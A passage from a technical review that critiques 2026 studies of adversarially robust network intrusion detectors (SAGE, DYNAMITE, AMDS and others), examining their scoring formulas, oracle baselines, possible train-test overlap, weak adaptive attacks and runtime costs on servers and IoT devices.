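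WUSTL-IIoT is the exception, because whether SAGE leads there depends on DeepFool's weight in the average. SAGE leads if DeepFool has more than about 6% of the weight and the other attacks share the rest equally. In the published average, DeepFool has a ninth of the weight, or 11%, and SAGE leads by 1.9 points. Counting the near-duplicates BIM and PGD as one attack would raise that lead to 3.0 points. There is no correct set of weights, because nobody knows how often real attackers would use each method.

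Chen and colleagues argue, broadly correctly, that selection helps most against strong attacks, where static defences perform very poorly. SAGE's largest gains in points were under DeepFool on UNSW-NB15 (37.0 to 62.4) and WUSTL-IIoT, and under CaFA on Edge-IIoTset (55.2 to 70.5). The largest gain on X-IIoTID was under SINI-FGSM (77.2 to 90.2), where the static defence was not especially weak. (Chen and colleagues attribute this 16.8% improvement to DeepFool, but their own scores show only a 9% improvement for DeepFool.) Operators concerned mainly with the worst case therefore have a better reason to use a selector than those concerned with the average.

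The WUSTL-IIoT scores also suggest a more cautious design. A system that used TRADES by default, and matched SAGE's scores under the four attacks where SAGE scored higher than TRADES, would average 65.4%, four points more than SAGE. It would have to recognise those four attacks reliably, which the experiment does not test.

### How close did the selectors come to the oracle?

Chen and colleagues also report small gaps between the selectors and the oracle, of 1.7 percentage points for DYNAMITE and 3.8 for SAGE, both on the most favourable dataset. The table adds the share of the possible gain that each selector achieved, which is its lead over the static defence divided by the oracle's lead over it.

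| | Gap to the oracle (points) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 1.7 | 82% |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 8.5 | 49% |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 8.4 | 51% |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 21.9 | 8% |
| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 11.0 | 29% |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 3.8 | 44% |

On Edge-IIoTset, the gap is small partly because the static defence was already within seven points of the oracle, and under DeepFool even the oracle scored only 10.4%.

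The gaps for DYNAMITE and SAGE are not comparable, because DYNAMITE's oracle chooses a defence once per altered copy of the test set, while SAGE's chooses once per flow. Suppose a copy holds 100 flows, and defence A labels only the first 50 correctly and defence B only the other 50. An oracle that must use one defence for the whole copy labels 50 flows correctly, while one that can choose for each flow labels all 100 correctly.

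DYNAMITE's oracle was therefore easier to match. On UNSW-NB15, it averaged 79.2% and SAGE's averaged 93.4%, although SAGE's also covered three more attacks and had one more defence to choose from. A good selector that chooses for each flow could beat DYNAMITE's oracle, even though Chen and colleagues call it the theoretical upper bound.

Also, the two averages behind the 1.7-point gap may not cover the same data. Chen and colleagues describe the oracle as choosing for all 24 altered copies, while the selector's test excludes the copies used in training.

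### Is SAGE better than DYNAMITE?

The SAGE study does not compare SAGE with DYNAMITE directly. Its "dynamic" baseline is the distance-based selector, not DYNAMITE. A rough comparison is still possible because the two studies share six attacks and two datasets.

Over those six attacks on UNSW-NB15, SAGE averaged 83.4% and DYNAMITE 77.5%. The undefended network's scores are almost identical in the two studies, which suggests that both used the same altered flows. Some of the difference probably comes from the defences themselves, because PGD training, the best static defence on this dataset in both studies, scored 2.6 points higher in the SAGE study. Chen and colleagues may have retrained it. Even so, SAGE beat PGD training by 11.2 points within its own study, compared with 7.9 for DYNAMITE.

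On WUSTL-IIoT the order reverses. SAGE averaged 64.7% over the six attacks and DYNAMITE 66.7%, and DYNAMITE led by 17 points under PGD. The comparison is weaker here because something else changed between the studies. Under ZOO, the undefended network scored 79.2% in the first and 90.5% in the second. Still, these results do not clearly show that the more elaborate selector is better in general.

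### What the selector's score measures

A static defence labels every flow in a copy, and its macro-F1 comes from counting all of those labels together. Chen and colleagues calculate the selector's score in another way. They take the macro-F1 of each defence and weight it by the share of flows that the selector sent there:

score = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × Fᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of flows sent to defence i, N is the total number of flows, and Fᵢ is the macro-F1 of defence i.

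Averaging the defences' scores would be fine for accuracy. If defences A and B handle the same number of flows and label 80% and 90% of them correctly, the whole system is 85% accurate. But Forman and Scholz explain in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that the F1 of the whole cannot be worked out from the F1 of its parts, because the effect of one example on F1 depends on which other examples are in the same group. In one of their examples, a text classifier's F1 was 69% when they averaged it over four parts of the data, and 58% when they counted the errors in all four parts together. They recommend counting the errors together, which was almost free of bias in simulations.

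The error can go in either direction. In each of these two invented cases, the selector sends 100 flows to defence A and 100 to defence B.

| | Malicious, caught | Malicious, missed | Benign, passed | Benign, false alarm | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** defence A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 47.4% |
| Defence B | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 47.4% |
| All flows together | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | **90.0%** |
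| Weighted score | | | | | **47.4%** |
| **Case 2:** defence A | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Defence B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 67.0% |
| All flows together | 25 | 30 | 145 | 0 | **76.6%** |
| Weighted score | | | | | **83.5%** |

In case 1, defence A receives mostly malicious flows and labels them all malicious, while defence B receives mostly benign flows and labels them all benign. Each has an F1 of zero on its rarer class, which halves its macro-F1. But the whole system labels 90% of flows correctly, so the weighted score greatly understates its performance. In case 2, defence A makes no errors on a group with few malicious flows. The formula gives that group half the weight, although it contains only 5 of the 55 malicious flows, so the score is seven points too high.

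These examples assume that Fᵢ covers only the flows sent to defence i. Chen and colleagues do not specify this in either paper, and Fᵢ might instead be the defence's macro-F1 on the whole altered copy. In that case the formula has a worse problem, because it does not measure whether the selector matched flows to defences correctly.

Suppose a copy has 100 malicious and 100 benign flows. Defence A is right about one half of each group and defence B is right about the other half, so each has a macro-F1 of 50% on the whole copy. A selector that sends every flow to the defence that classifies it correctly makes no errors, and one that always picks the other defence gets every flow wrong. The formula gives both selectors 50%.

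DYNAMITE's results fit this second reading. Its score was below the oracle's under all six attacks on both datasets, and under this reading it could not have been higher, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If this is how Chen and colleagues calculated the score, the results show that the selector tended to choose defences that do well against each attack, but not how many flows the combined system would have labelled correctly.

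In SAGE's results for ZOO on WUSTL-IIoT, the distance-based selector scored 99.59%, slightly more than the oracle's 99.51%, although the oracle is supposed to be the upper bound. The scoring formula could explain this. So could flows that every defence misclassifies, because macro-F1 depends on which wrong label they receive.

The selector's score and the static defence's score measure different things, and case 2 shows that the formula alone can create a difference of seven points. A lead of two or three points is therefore hard to interpret, although none of this shows that the reported gains are too high. Collecting the final label of every flow, whichever defence produced it, and calculating macro-F1 once would fix the problem. Chen and colleagues could do this without new experiments if they kept the predictions.

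### Did the selector see the test flows in training?

Altered copies of the same flows apparently appear in both the training and the test data, so a selector could do well by recognising flows from its training data. The static defences did not have this advantage because they were trained on a separate set of flows.

Some of the distance-based selector's scores seem to result from having copies of the test flows in its training data. On Edge-IIoTset, it matched the oracle, scoring 100% both on clean data and under ZOO. ZOO had little effect on the undefended networks, so it may have changed the flows very little. The training sample closest to a clean flow would then often be the ZOO copy of that same flow, stored with a defence that labels it correctly, and the selector could simply reuse that defence.

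Recognition cannot explain all the results, however. Under DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT, the distance-based selector scored 28.6% and the oracle 64.1%, so looking up similar flows worked poorly there. SAGE's own result on that dataset is also mostly free of the problem, because its selector trained on 1% of the labelled samples from nine altered copies. At most 9% of the original flows could therefore have appeared in its training data.

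On UNSW-NB15 and X-IIoTID, the selector trained on 50% of the samples, and these probably included at least one altered copy of nearly every test flow. SAGE's lead was largest on these two datasets, at 8.8 and 4.6 points. It was 3.0 points on Edge-IIoTset, where the selector trained on 10% of the samples, and 1.9 points on WUSTL-IIoT. This pattern would be expected if recognising altered copies from training helped the selector, but four datasets that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish that it did.

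The choice of these shares is a smaller problem. Chen and colleagues report the best share for each dataset but mention no separate validation set, so they may have chosen it using the test results, which would favour SAGE slightly. This could matter where SAGE's lead is small. They report that training on 1% of the labels beat training on all of them by up to 3.4 points, which is more than SAGE's lead over the static defence on WUSTL-IIoT.

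## Can a detector infer the kind of attack and adjust its response?

Olukola and Rahimi published AMDS, an "attack-aware multi-stage defence system", in March 2026. It runs six models on every flow. When a flow looks altered, AMDS estimates what kind of attack altered it and gives more weight to the models that do best against that kind. Under attack, it was 4.5 points more accurate than an adversarially trained ensemble, but almost all of that gain came from one test, which added random noise to the flows.

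### Three signals

The six models are a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, logistic regression and a small neural network. Each gives a probability for each of seven labels. AMDS then computes three signals:

- **Entropy** is −Σ p log p, where p is the ensemble's probability for each label. It is high when the ensemble as a whole is unsure.
- **Disagreement** is the variance of the six models' probabilities for a label, averaged over the labels. If all six models give "benign" 50%, there is none. If three are certain of "benign" and three are certain of "flood", there is a lot, although the average is still 50%.
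- **Anomaly** is the Mahalanobis distance between the flow x and benign training traffic, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). Here μ is the average benign flow and Σ records how the features vary together. A flow with many packets and hardly any bytes can therefore be far from benign traffic, even if both values are common on their own.

AMDS rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

suspicion score = α × entropy + β × disagreement + γ × anomaly, with α + β + γ = 1

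Olukola and Rahimi chose weights that maximise the AUC, which here is the probability that a random altered flow scores higher than a random clean one. They found one generic set of weights for all attacks and a separate set for each attack. They then averaged the attack-specific sets within two categories, gradient attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, and distribution-shift attacks, which change the statistics of the traffic without using a model.

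| Weights | Entropy (α) | Disagreement (β) | Anomaly (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.163 | 0.333 | 0.504 |
| Gradient | 0.294 | 0.452 | 0.253 |
| Distribution shift | 0.443 | 0.187 | 0.370 |

### One flow through the system

Suppose an altered password-guessing flow arrives. The weights and rules below are real, but the probabilities, accuracies and signals are invented. Each model puts the rest of its probability on "brute force".

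| Model | Probability of "benign" | Accuracy on distribution-shift attacks | Resulting model weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.9 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 50% | 0.07 |
| XGBoost | 0.8 | 50% | 0.07 |
| LightGBM | 0.6 | 50% | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.2 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Neural network | 0.4 | 90% | 0.43 |

1. **Fast exit.** If the ensemble's top probability is above 0.85 and disagreement is below 0.15, AMDS reports the flow as unaltered and returns the majority label. Here the average for "benign" is only 0.60, so the flow continues.
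2. **First score.** Suppose the rescaled signals are 0.35 for entropy, 0.40 for disagreement and 0.62 for anomaly. The generic weights give a score of 0.50.
3. **Category.** The anomaly signal is above 0.50, so AMDS assumes a distribution-shift attack. At 0.50 or below, it would assume a gradient attack.
4. **Second score.** The distribution-shift weights give 0.443 × 0.35 + 0.187 × 0.40 + 0.370 × 0.62 = 0.46. AMDS flags the flow if this exceeds a threshold, which Olukola and Rahimi set to allow 10% false positives. Suppose the threshold is 0.40.
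5. **Reweighting.** Each model's weight is proportional to the cube of its accuracy on the assumed category. The weighted probability of "benign" is 0.43, so the label changes from "benign" to "brute force".

If the anomaly signal is within 0.09 of the 0.50 boundary, AMDS averages the new weights with equal weights. If the signal were 0.56, the second score would be 0.44, so AMDS would still flag the flow as altered. But the label would stay "benign" because the probability of "benign" would be 0.51.

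A selector would have used only the neural network. Reweighting still uses all six models, so a wrong guess about the attack does less damage, but the system has to run every model. Reweighting also cannot help much when all six misclassify an altered flow.

Two parts of the published procedure have no effect. The first score is never used, because the anomaly signal alone determines the category and the second score alone determines whether AMDS flags the flow. The other is the disagreement limit in the fast exit. Even if all six models were certain of different labels, disagreement would be only 0.119, which is within the limit, so the exit depends on confidence alone.

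### Most of the gain comes from random noise

These are the accuracy scores on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in per cent:

| Attack | Standard ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.9 | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| PGD, limit on each feature | 95.9 | 96.5 | 94.2 |
| PGD, limit on total distance | 82.6 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| SPSA (estimates gradients from queries) | 95.7 | 91.4 | 95.0 |
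| "Injection" (random noise) | 54.5 | 53.4 | 83.8 |
| "Morphing" (constant offset) | 49.1 | 48.9 | 55.2 |
| **Average under attack** | **80.9** | **80.3** | **84.8** |
| Clean data | 98.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 |

AMDS averaged 1.0 point lower than the adversarially trained ensemble on the five gradient attacks and 18.4 points higher on the two distribution-shift attacks. Injection accounts for 4.3 of the 4.5 points of overall gain. Without it, AMDS would average 85.0%, the adversarially trained ensemble 84.8% and the standard ensemble 85.3%.

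Injection adds random noise to every feature, with a scale of 0.05 standard deviations. Morphing adds 0.05 standard deviations to every feature. Neither searches for a change that would fool the detector. *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (Le, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats random noise as a stress test and reports it separately from attacks that optimise against the model. It seems right to read the AMDS result the same way. Knowing that a detector tolerates noise is useful, but it is weak evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker who is trying to evade it.

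The comparison also favours AMDS, because Olukola and Rahimi used noisy and shifted flows to learn its weights but used only PGD flows to train the adversarial ensemble. It would be fairer to train that ensemble on noisy and shifted flows as well. Another useful test would be to apply the model weights for distribution shift to every flow, which would show whether inferring the attack helps.

The gradient attacks in the AMDS study left little lost accuracy to recover. FGSM lowered the standard ensemble's accuracy by only 2.4 points. In Alatawi's experiments, FGSM evaded ordinary ensembles 95% of the time and PGD 98%. The two studies used different data and attack settings, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the AMDS attacks look weak.

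### More false alarms

The clean test set seems to have contained only benign flows. On clean data, the standard ensemble had 98.3% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 49.6%, and AMDS had 96.3% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 32.7%. A benign-only test would produce exactly these scores if the standard ensemble wrongly used one other label and AMDS wrongly used two. The benign class would have an F1 of 99.1% for the standard ensemble and 98.1% for AMDS, and each wrongly used label would add a zero to the average.

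If so, clean accuracy is 100% minus the false-positive rate. AMDS raised false alarms on 3.7% of benign flows, compared with 1.7% for the standard ensemble and 0.7% for the adversarially trained one. On a network with a million benign flows a day, AMDS would raise 37,000 false alarms a day, compared with 7,000 for the adversarially trained ensemble.

The F1 scores also help explain the morphing result. On a test set where 49.1% of flows are benign, the standard ensemble's 49.1% accuracy and 11.0% F1 match those of a detector that labels every flow benign. AMDS was therefore only about six percentage points more accurate than such a detector.

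### Can the suspicion score recognise altered flows?

Olukola and Rahimi report conflicting figures for how well the suspicion score works. Their text gives an AUC of 97.1% for the generic weights, but their comparison across the seven attacks gives an average of 57.9%. Pooling the attacks cannot explain the difference. A pooled AUC measured against the same clean flows is a weighted average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, which is 96.7% for morphing.

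The figures for the category weights also conflict. The gradient weights have an AUC of 0.702 in the text, but the two-stage method, which applies those weights to flows it assigns to the gradient category, has 0.943 against FGSM. Weights optimised specifically for FGSM reached only 0.743, and it is hard to see how an average of several sets of weights could do so much better.

In a third table, AMDS detects only 2.4% of FGSM flows. A random score would flag 10% at a false-positive rate of 10%. If the score itself caught only 2.4% at that rate, its AUC could not exceed about 0.90. The fast exit may explain part of this, because AMDS never scores flows that leave there. In that case, an AUC of 0.943 would describe a score the system often does not use. Only 9% of all flows reached the reweighting step.

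Olukola and Rahimi also report that AMDS correctly inferred the category of all seven attacks. The average anomaly signal was 0.68 to 0.85 for the distribution-shift attacks and 0.15 to 0.25 for the gradient attacks. But the noise and offset had a scale of 0.05 standard deviations, while FGSM and the standard PGD attack had a budget of 0.02. The threshold may therefore separate attacks by the size of the change rather than by kind. Running FGSM with a budget of 0.05 would help to settle this.

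### No gain on UNSW-NB15

On UNSW-NB15, AMDS was 52.7% accurate under attack, 0.2 percentage points below the standard ensemble. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to the dataset's larger number of features, which by their estimate makes an attack with the same budget about 1.57 times as strong as on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They argue that an adaptive defence can do little once attacks overwhelm the underlying models.

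The follow-up test does not fit this explanation well. Halving the budget to 0.01 should have made the attacks weaker than those on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even after multiplying it by 1.57. Weaker attacks should have raised the standard ensemble's accuracy, but it fell from 52.9% to 51.5%. AMDS did move ahead, but only by 0.5 percentage points.

Olukola and Rahimi rule out poor models because clean accuracy was 98.5%. If the clean test again contained only benign flows, that figure measures only how rarely the models raised false alarms. The models might have missed many malicious UNSW-NB15 flows even before anyone altered them, and testing them on unaltered malicious flows would settle this.

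### The adaptive test

Olukola and Rahimi also tested an attacker who knows the whole system and tries to cause a wrong label while lowering the suspicion score. The first variant of this attack starts from benign samples and searches in random directions, and the second starts from FGSM-altered flows and uses approximate gradients.

| Attack | Standard ensemble, accuracy | AMDS, accuracy | Flagged by AMDS |
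|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD, limit on each feature | 95.5% | 93.4% | 1.8% |
| PGD, limit on total distance | 83.4% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Adaptive, starting from FGSM | 95.8% | 94.4% | 3.1% |

The reported attack success rates are 2.1% for the first variant and 4.2% for the second. These equal the standard ensemble's error rates, while AMDS misclassified 3.9% and 5.6% of the flows. The standard ensemble was more accurate than AMDS under every attack in the table, including both adaptive ones.

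Neither variant lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacker's goals may conflict, because it is hard to reduce entropy, disagreement and anomaly while keeping the label wrong. But an attacker who disguises malicious traffic wants all six models to be confident that it is benign, which would make the label wrong and reduce entropy and disagreement. If the ensemble's confidence passed 0.85, the flow would also take the fast exit and never receive a score.

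A more likely explanation is that the attacks were weak. The second variant lowered AMDS's accuracy only 0.2 points further than ordinary FGSM did, and both PGD attacks did more damage than either adaptive variant. An attacker with full knowledge could have used PGD instead. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting altered inputs, warns that a defence can appear robust only because an attack fails to optimise through it. This is a particular risk with tree-based models, whose outputs often stay the same after a small change in the input.

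Le and colleagues describe a stronger design for their own defence, which filters the features, averages several models and lowers its confidence in unusual flows. Their adaptive version of PGD targets all these steps together. For neural networks, it uses a differentiable approximation of the whole defence, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. Olukola and Rahimi caution that their two variants do not guarantee robustness.

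### Other staged defences from 2026

Alatawi provides better evidence that a detector can identify the attack. The first stage of the AR-NIDS system labels each flow as normal, an ordinary attack or an altered attack. The second stage identifies the method used to alter the attack, and was right 97% of the time across eight methods. It was trained on the same eight methods, so the test does not show how it would handle a new one.

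AR-NIDS does not use the type of attack to change its response. Its first stage is a fixed ensemble trained on all eight attacks, which reduced their average success rate from 56% to 3%. Seven attacks never succeeded, and the eighth, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time. The altered flows were built against another model, so this was not an adaptive test. Still, the result suggests that a detector with examples of the likely attacks may not need to choose its response at runtime.

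Staged systems also differ in which flows they check twice. *CITADEL* (2026), which detects radio jamming in industrial networks, uses a lightweight first stage and sends only suspicious signals to a second. As its designers describe it, an attacker could therefore escape detection by evading the first stage alone. The fast exit in AMDS has the same weakness. CITADEL's designers argue, however, that an attacker must evade both stages, and that the changes needed to evade one make it harder to evade the other.

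Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, do the opposite and recheck the flows that the first stage labels benign. The second stage is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct benign traffic. It flags any flow it reconstructs badly. When added to adversarial training, this second check raised the detection rate from 90.3% to 93.0% on NSL-KDD, but only from 99.8% to almost 100% on UNSW-NB15. It may also raise false alarms. On UNSW-NB15 with all attacks included, the full system's F1 was 78.6%, below the 82.9% of a simple model that labels each flow by its nearest neighbours.

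The layered system in *SHIELD-IDS* reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for an undefended neural network. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% in relative terms, which the paper misreports as 17.4 percentage points. An undefended support vector machine scored 86.5%, but its precision and F1 are exactly what it would get by giving every flow the same label. The full system's scores match those of a detector that got every flow in the smaller class wrong, so the test gives no evidence that the layers could tell malicious flows from benign ones.

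Le and colleagues found that adding layers of defence can make a detector worse. On a dataset of web traffic, their full defence reduced XGBoost's accuracy on clean data from 98.3% to 55.9%. Under noise and gradient attacks, accuracy with the full defence was about 54% to 55%. With adversarial training alone, XGBoost averaged about 92% under attack. The most fragile layer was a filter that replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the list. *SHIELD-IDS* uses the same filter, although the order of features in a flow record is arbitrary, so the filter may replace a packet count with a duration.

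## What does choosing at runtime cost?

A system that chooses among defences needs time to choose, and every defence must be trained and ready beforehand. In Chen and colleagues' published timings, their selectors take less than half as long as a single static defence, but those figures probably leave out the time to run the chosen defence. With that time included, choosing and running a defence takes about 40% longer than using one defence throughout.

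### A simple cost model

Let cᵢ be the time that defence i takes to classify one flow.

- **A selector** makes its choice and then runs one defence. If it sends a share pᵢ of the flows to defence i, the average time is c_selector + Σ pᵢcᵢ.
- **A vote** runs every defence on every flow, which takes Σ cᵢ.
- **A staged system** runs its first stage on every flow and its later stages on only some. If a share qⱼ of the flows reaches stage j, the average time is c₁ + q₂c₂ + q₃c₃.

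Suppose, using invented numbers, that three defences take 0.5, 1 and 3 milliseconds (ms) per flow. The selector takes 0.2 ms per flow and sends them 50%, 30% and 20% of the flows, respectively. The staged system runs the same defences in order, with 20% of flows reaching the second and 5% reaching the third.

| Design | Calculation (ms) | Time per flow | Flows per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.6 | 1.35 ms | 741 |
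| Vote | 0.5 + 1 + 3 | 4.5 ms | 222 |
| Staged | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 | 0.85 ms | 1,176 |

The selector is faster than always using the 3 ms defence and slower than always using the 1 ms one. If all three defences took the same time, the selector would be slower than using any one of them alone, because choosing a defence also takes time.

These averages also depend on the traffic, which attackers partly control. If an attacker sent only flows that reach the third stage, the staged system would take 4.5 ms per flow and lose four-fifths of its capacity. The selector would slow to 3.2 ms per flow if every flow went to the slowest defence. The vote takes 4.5 ms per flow regardless of the traffic. With enough processors, it could run the defences in parallel and answer in 3 ms, but would still do the same amount of computation.

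### The published timings

Chen and colleagues timed DYNAMITE, and later SAGE, on a server with a 16-core processor and an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The table gives milliseconds per flow. The numbers in brackets are flows per second, assuming the system handles one flow at a time.

| | Trained selector | Distance-based selector | Best static defence | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
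| DYNAMITE, UNSW-NB15 | 0.84 (1,191) | not tested | 2.20 (455) | 22.1 (45) |
| DYNAMITE, WUSTL-IIoT | 0.67 (1,499) | not tested | 2.21 (452) | 24.3 (41) |
| SAGE, UNSW-NB15 | 0.89 (1,124) | 0.68 (1,471) | 2.21 (452) | 24.3 (41) |
| SAGE, WUSTL-IIoT | 0.92 (1,087) | 0.69 (1,449) | 2.43 (412) | 26.7 (37) |
| SAGE, X-IIoTID | 0.85 (1,176) | 0.63 (1,587) | 2.13 (469) | 23.4 (43) |
| SAGE, Edge-IIoTset | 1.01 (990) | 0.72 (1,389) | 2.42 (413) | 26.6 (38) |

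From these figures, Chen and colleagues conclude that SAGE is up to 29 times as fast as the oracle and about 2.5 times as fast as the best static defence. They attribute part of this speed to active learning. But DYNAMITE, which doesn't use active learning, took less time than SAGE on both datasets that the studies share. Active learning reduces the amount of data the selector trains on, but that doesn't necessarily make its decisions faster.

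### How can choosing be faster than not choosing?

The selectors may appear faster than the static defence because the figures cover only the time taken to choose a defence, or because the selectors usually choose defences that run much faster than the static one. Both papers describe the figures as the time for defence selection. However, Chen and colleagues also attribute SAGE's speed to running only one defence per flow, which suggests that its figure includes the time to run that defence.

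The oracle's timings support the first explanation. In the SAGE study, the oracle takes 11.0 times as long as the best static defence on all four datasets, even though the best static defence differs between datasets. The portfolio has ten defences, and at least one of them, RSLAD, comes in two versions, so the oracle may well have run 11 models. The simplest interpretation is that every model takes about 2.2 ms, in which case no choice of defence could bring the total below 1 ms. One would also expect similar running times, because most of the defences use adversarial training, which changes a network's parameters but not its size or speed.

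A static defence involves no choice, so its 2.2 ms must be the time to classify a flow. The published figures therefore seem to compare SAGE's time to choose a defence with the static defence's time to classify a flow. Adding the two gives 3.0 to 3.4 ms per flow for SAGE, or about 290 to 340 flows per second, compared with 410 to 470 for the static defence. At the UNSW-NB15 speeds, a network with 1,000 flows per second would need four servers for SAGE and three for the static defence.

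The oracle is a poor baseline for measuring time saved because nobody could deploy it. Its timing is more useful as an estimate for a vote among the whole portfolio, which an operator could deploy. SAGE would be about eight times as fast as that vote, when its time includes running the chosen defence. A vote among only three defences would take about 6.6 ms, roughly twice as long as SAGE.

The absolute times may reflect the software more than the defences. Olukola and Rahimi used an older GPU and report 0.16 ms per flow for AMDS, which runs six models on each flow. Batching is one likely reason for the difference. Each call to a model has a fixed overhead, so handling 1,000 flows in one call reduces the overhead per flow. Chen and colleagues do not report how many flows they sent in each call. Batching would probably speed up every design, but a selector would benefit less than a static defence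 because it splits each batch among as many as ten models.

The distance-based selector was even faster than SAGE, but its speed may depend on how much data it stores. If it compares each flow with 450,000 stored samples of 43 features, it computes about 19 million differences per flow. A search index could avoid most of these calculations. A trained selector does not look up its training samples, so adding more need not slow it down.

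### Why AMDS became slower by skipping work

AMDS has a fast exit for flows that its ensemble labels confidently. Olukola and Rahimi found that 76.5% of flows took this exit and skipped the Mahalanobis distance, the anomaly signal that compares a flow with benign traffic. Accuracy was the same with and without the exit, but throughput fell from 6,172 to 4,989 flows per second, and the average time per flow rose from 0.16 to 0.20 ms.

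Olukola and Rahimi attribute the loss to routing overhead. The cost model shows that there was little to gain, because AMDS runs all six models before any flow can leave, which puts most of the work in the first stage. With 77 features, the distance calculation needs roughly 77², or 5,900, multiplications, which a modern processor can do in microseconds. Sorting the flows evidently took longer than the calculations it avoided.

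The exit might be worthwhile on UNSW-NB15, where 190 features would make the distance calculation about six times as large, but Olukola and Rahimi do not report timings for that dataset. More flows might also leave early on a real network, because the test set appears to have held more altered flows (3,500) than clean ones (2,000), but every flow would still have to go through six models first. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that operators who need high throughput may prefer AMDS without the exit.

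A staged system saves much more if its first stage is a single fast model. But AMDS uses disagreement between models to recognise altered flows, which a single model cannot provide.

### Costs before the first flow arrives

A selector needs a whole portfolio of trained models instead of the one that a static defence needs. Some of them take a lot of computation to train. PGD training with ten attack steps, for example, computes about eleven gradients per model update, compared with one in ordinary training. All the models also have to stay in memory, because the selector may choose any of them for the next flow.

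A trained selector needs altered flows to learn from, and the attacks that generate them differ greatly in how much computation they need. ZOO needs thousands of queries per flow, so altering a test set of 50,000 flows would take at least 100 million queries. Olukola and Rahimi generated 1,000 flows for most of their attacks but only 500 for the Carlini and Wagner attack because of the computation it needs.

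Chen and colleagues also describe the best-defence labels as requiring a lot of computation, but their own timings suggest a modest amount. Running every defence on a flow takes 24.3 ms, so labelling the 450,000 altered flows in the earlier example (50,000 test flows under nine attacks) would take about three hours on their server. Labelling only 1% of the flows would take less than two minutes, if the designer chose them before running the defences.

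On WUSTL-IIoT, where 1% of the labels was enough, Chen and colleagues found that random sampling needed many more labels than active learning to reach similar scores. But on the two datasets where 50% worked best, 50% was the largest budget they allowed. A larger budget might have worked better, and saving a few hours of labelling would not justify accepting a weaker selector.

Later changes bring some of these costs back. The estimates below use the same 50,000 flows and nine attacks:

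| Change | What the designer has to redo | Time to run the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one defence | Train it, run it on all 450,000 altered flows, update the labels and retrain the selector | About 17 minutes |
| Add one attack | Alter the 50,000 flows, run every defence on them and retrain the selector | About 20 minutes |
| Change the flow features | Everything | About 3 hours |

These times don't include training or generating the altered flows, which may well take longer. A simple vote doesn't need the labels or the selector, so replacing a member requires training only the new one.

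Apollon learns from feedback and needs neither altered flows nor best-defence labels, which Paya and colleagues present as a practical advantage over adversarial training. It takes longer to train than any of its classifiers would alone, because it trains all five kinds of classifier separately on both clusters of flows. Each flow belongs to only one cluster, so each kind of classifier trains on it once, and using two clusters does not necessarily double the training time. Apollon must, however, store ten models instead of five.

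Apollon's choice at runtime takes very little computation. It compares the flow with two cluster centres and draws five random numbers. However, Apollon often ran two classifiers on the same flow, which takes longer than running one.

### From a data-centre server to a small device

Chen and colleagues designed both systems for the Internet of Things, where the hardware is far weaker than their server. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites measurements from a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B+, a small computer that often connects such devices to a wider network. On Edge-IIoTset, a LightGBM detector took 27 ms and used 6.75 millijoules per prediction. It needed about 75 kilobytes of storage and 1 kilobyte of working memory.

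One lightweight detector on the Raspberry Pi therefore took as long as the SAGE oracle's whole portfolio did on the server, with the same dataset. If a selector and its chosen defence each needed as much time and energy as this detector, the system would take 54 ms per flow, handle about 18 flows per second and use twice the energy of the detector alone. A vote among ten such models would take 270 ms per flow and handle fewer than four flows per second. Defences built on neural networks would probably be slower, because deep-learning models generally need more computation than small tree-based ones.

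Storage is a smaller problem if the models are small. Ten copies of the LightGBM detector would fit in 750 kilobytes. *A-THENA* (2026) describes a neural network for a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, which has 512 megabytes of memory. One version has 5,077 parameters, which take up about 20 kilobytes at four bytes each. These are ordinary detectors, though, and a network that has to resist evasion may need to be larger.

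*LUT-Compiled Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Lightweight DoS Detection on IoT Edge Devices* (2026) sets stricter targets for such devices: less than 1 ms per flow, a model under 10 megabytes and no GPU. Speed matters most during a flood, when the number of flows jumps and a slow detector falls behind. SAGE's selector took nearly 1 ms on a powerful server, before any defence had run. The LightGBM detector took 27 times as long as the 1 ms limit without any selector, so a device that slow could not meet the limit even with a static defence.

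An operator could avoid these limits by sending the devices' flow records to a central server and choosing the defence there. But that adds network delay, and the devices lose their protection if the connection fails.

### When each change has a price

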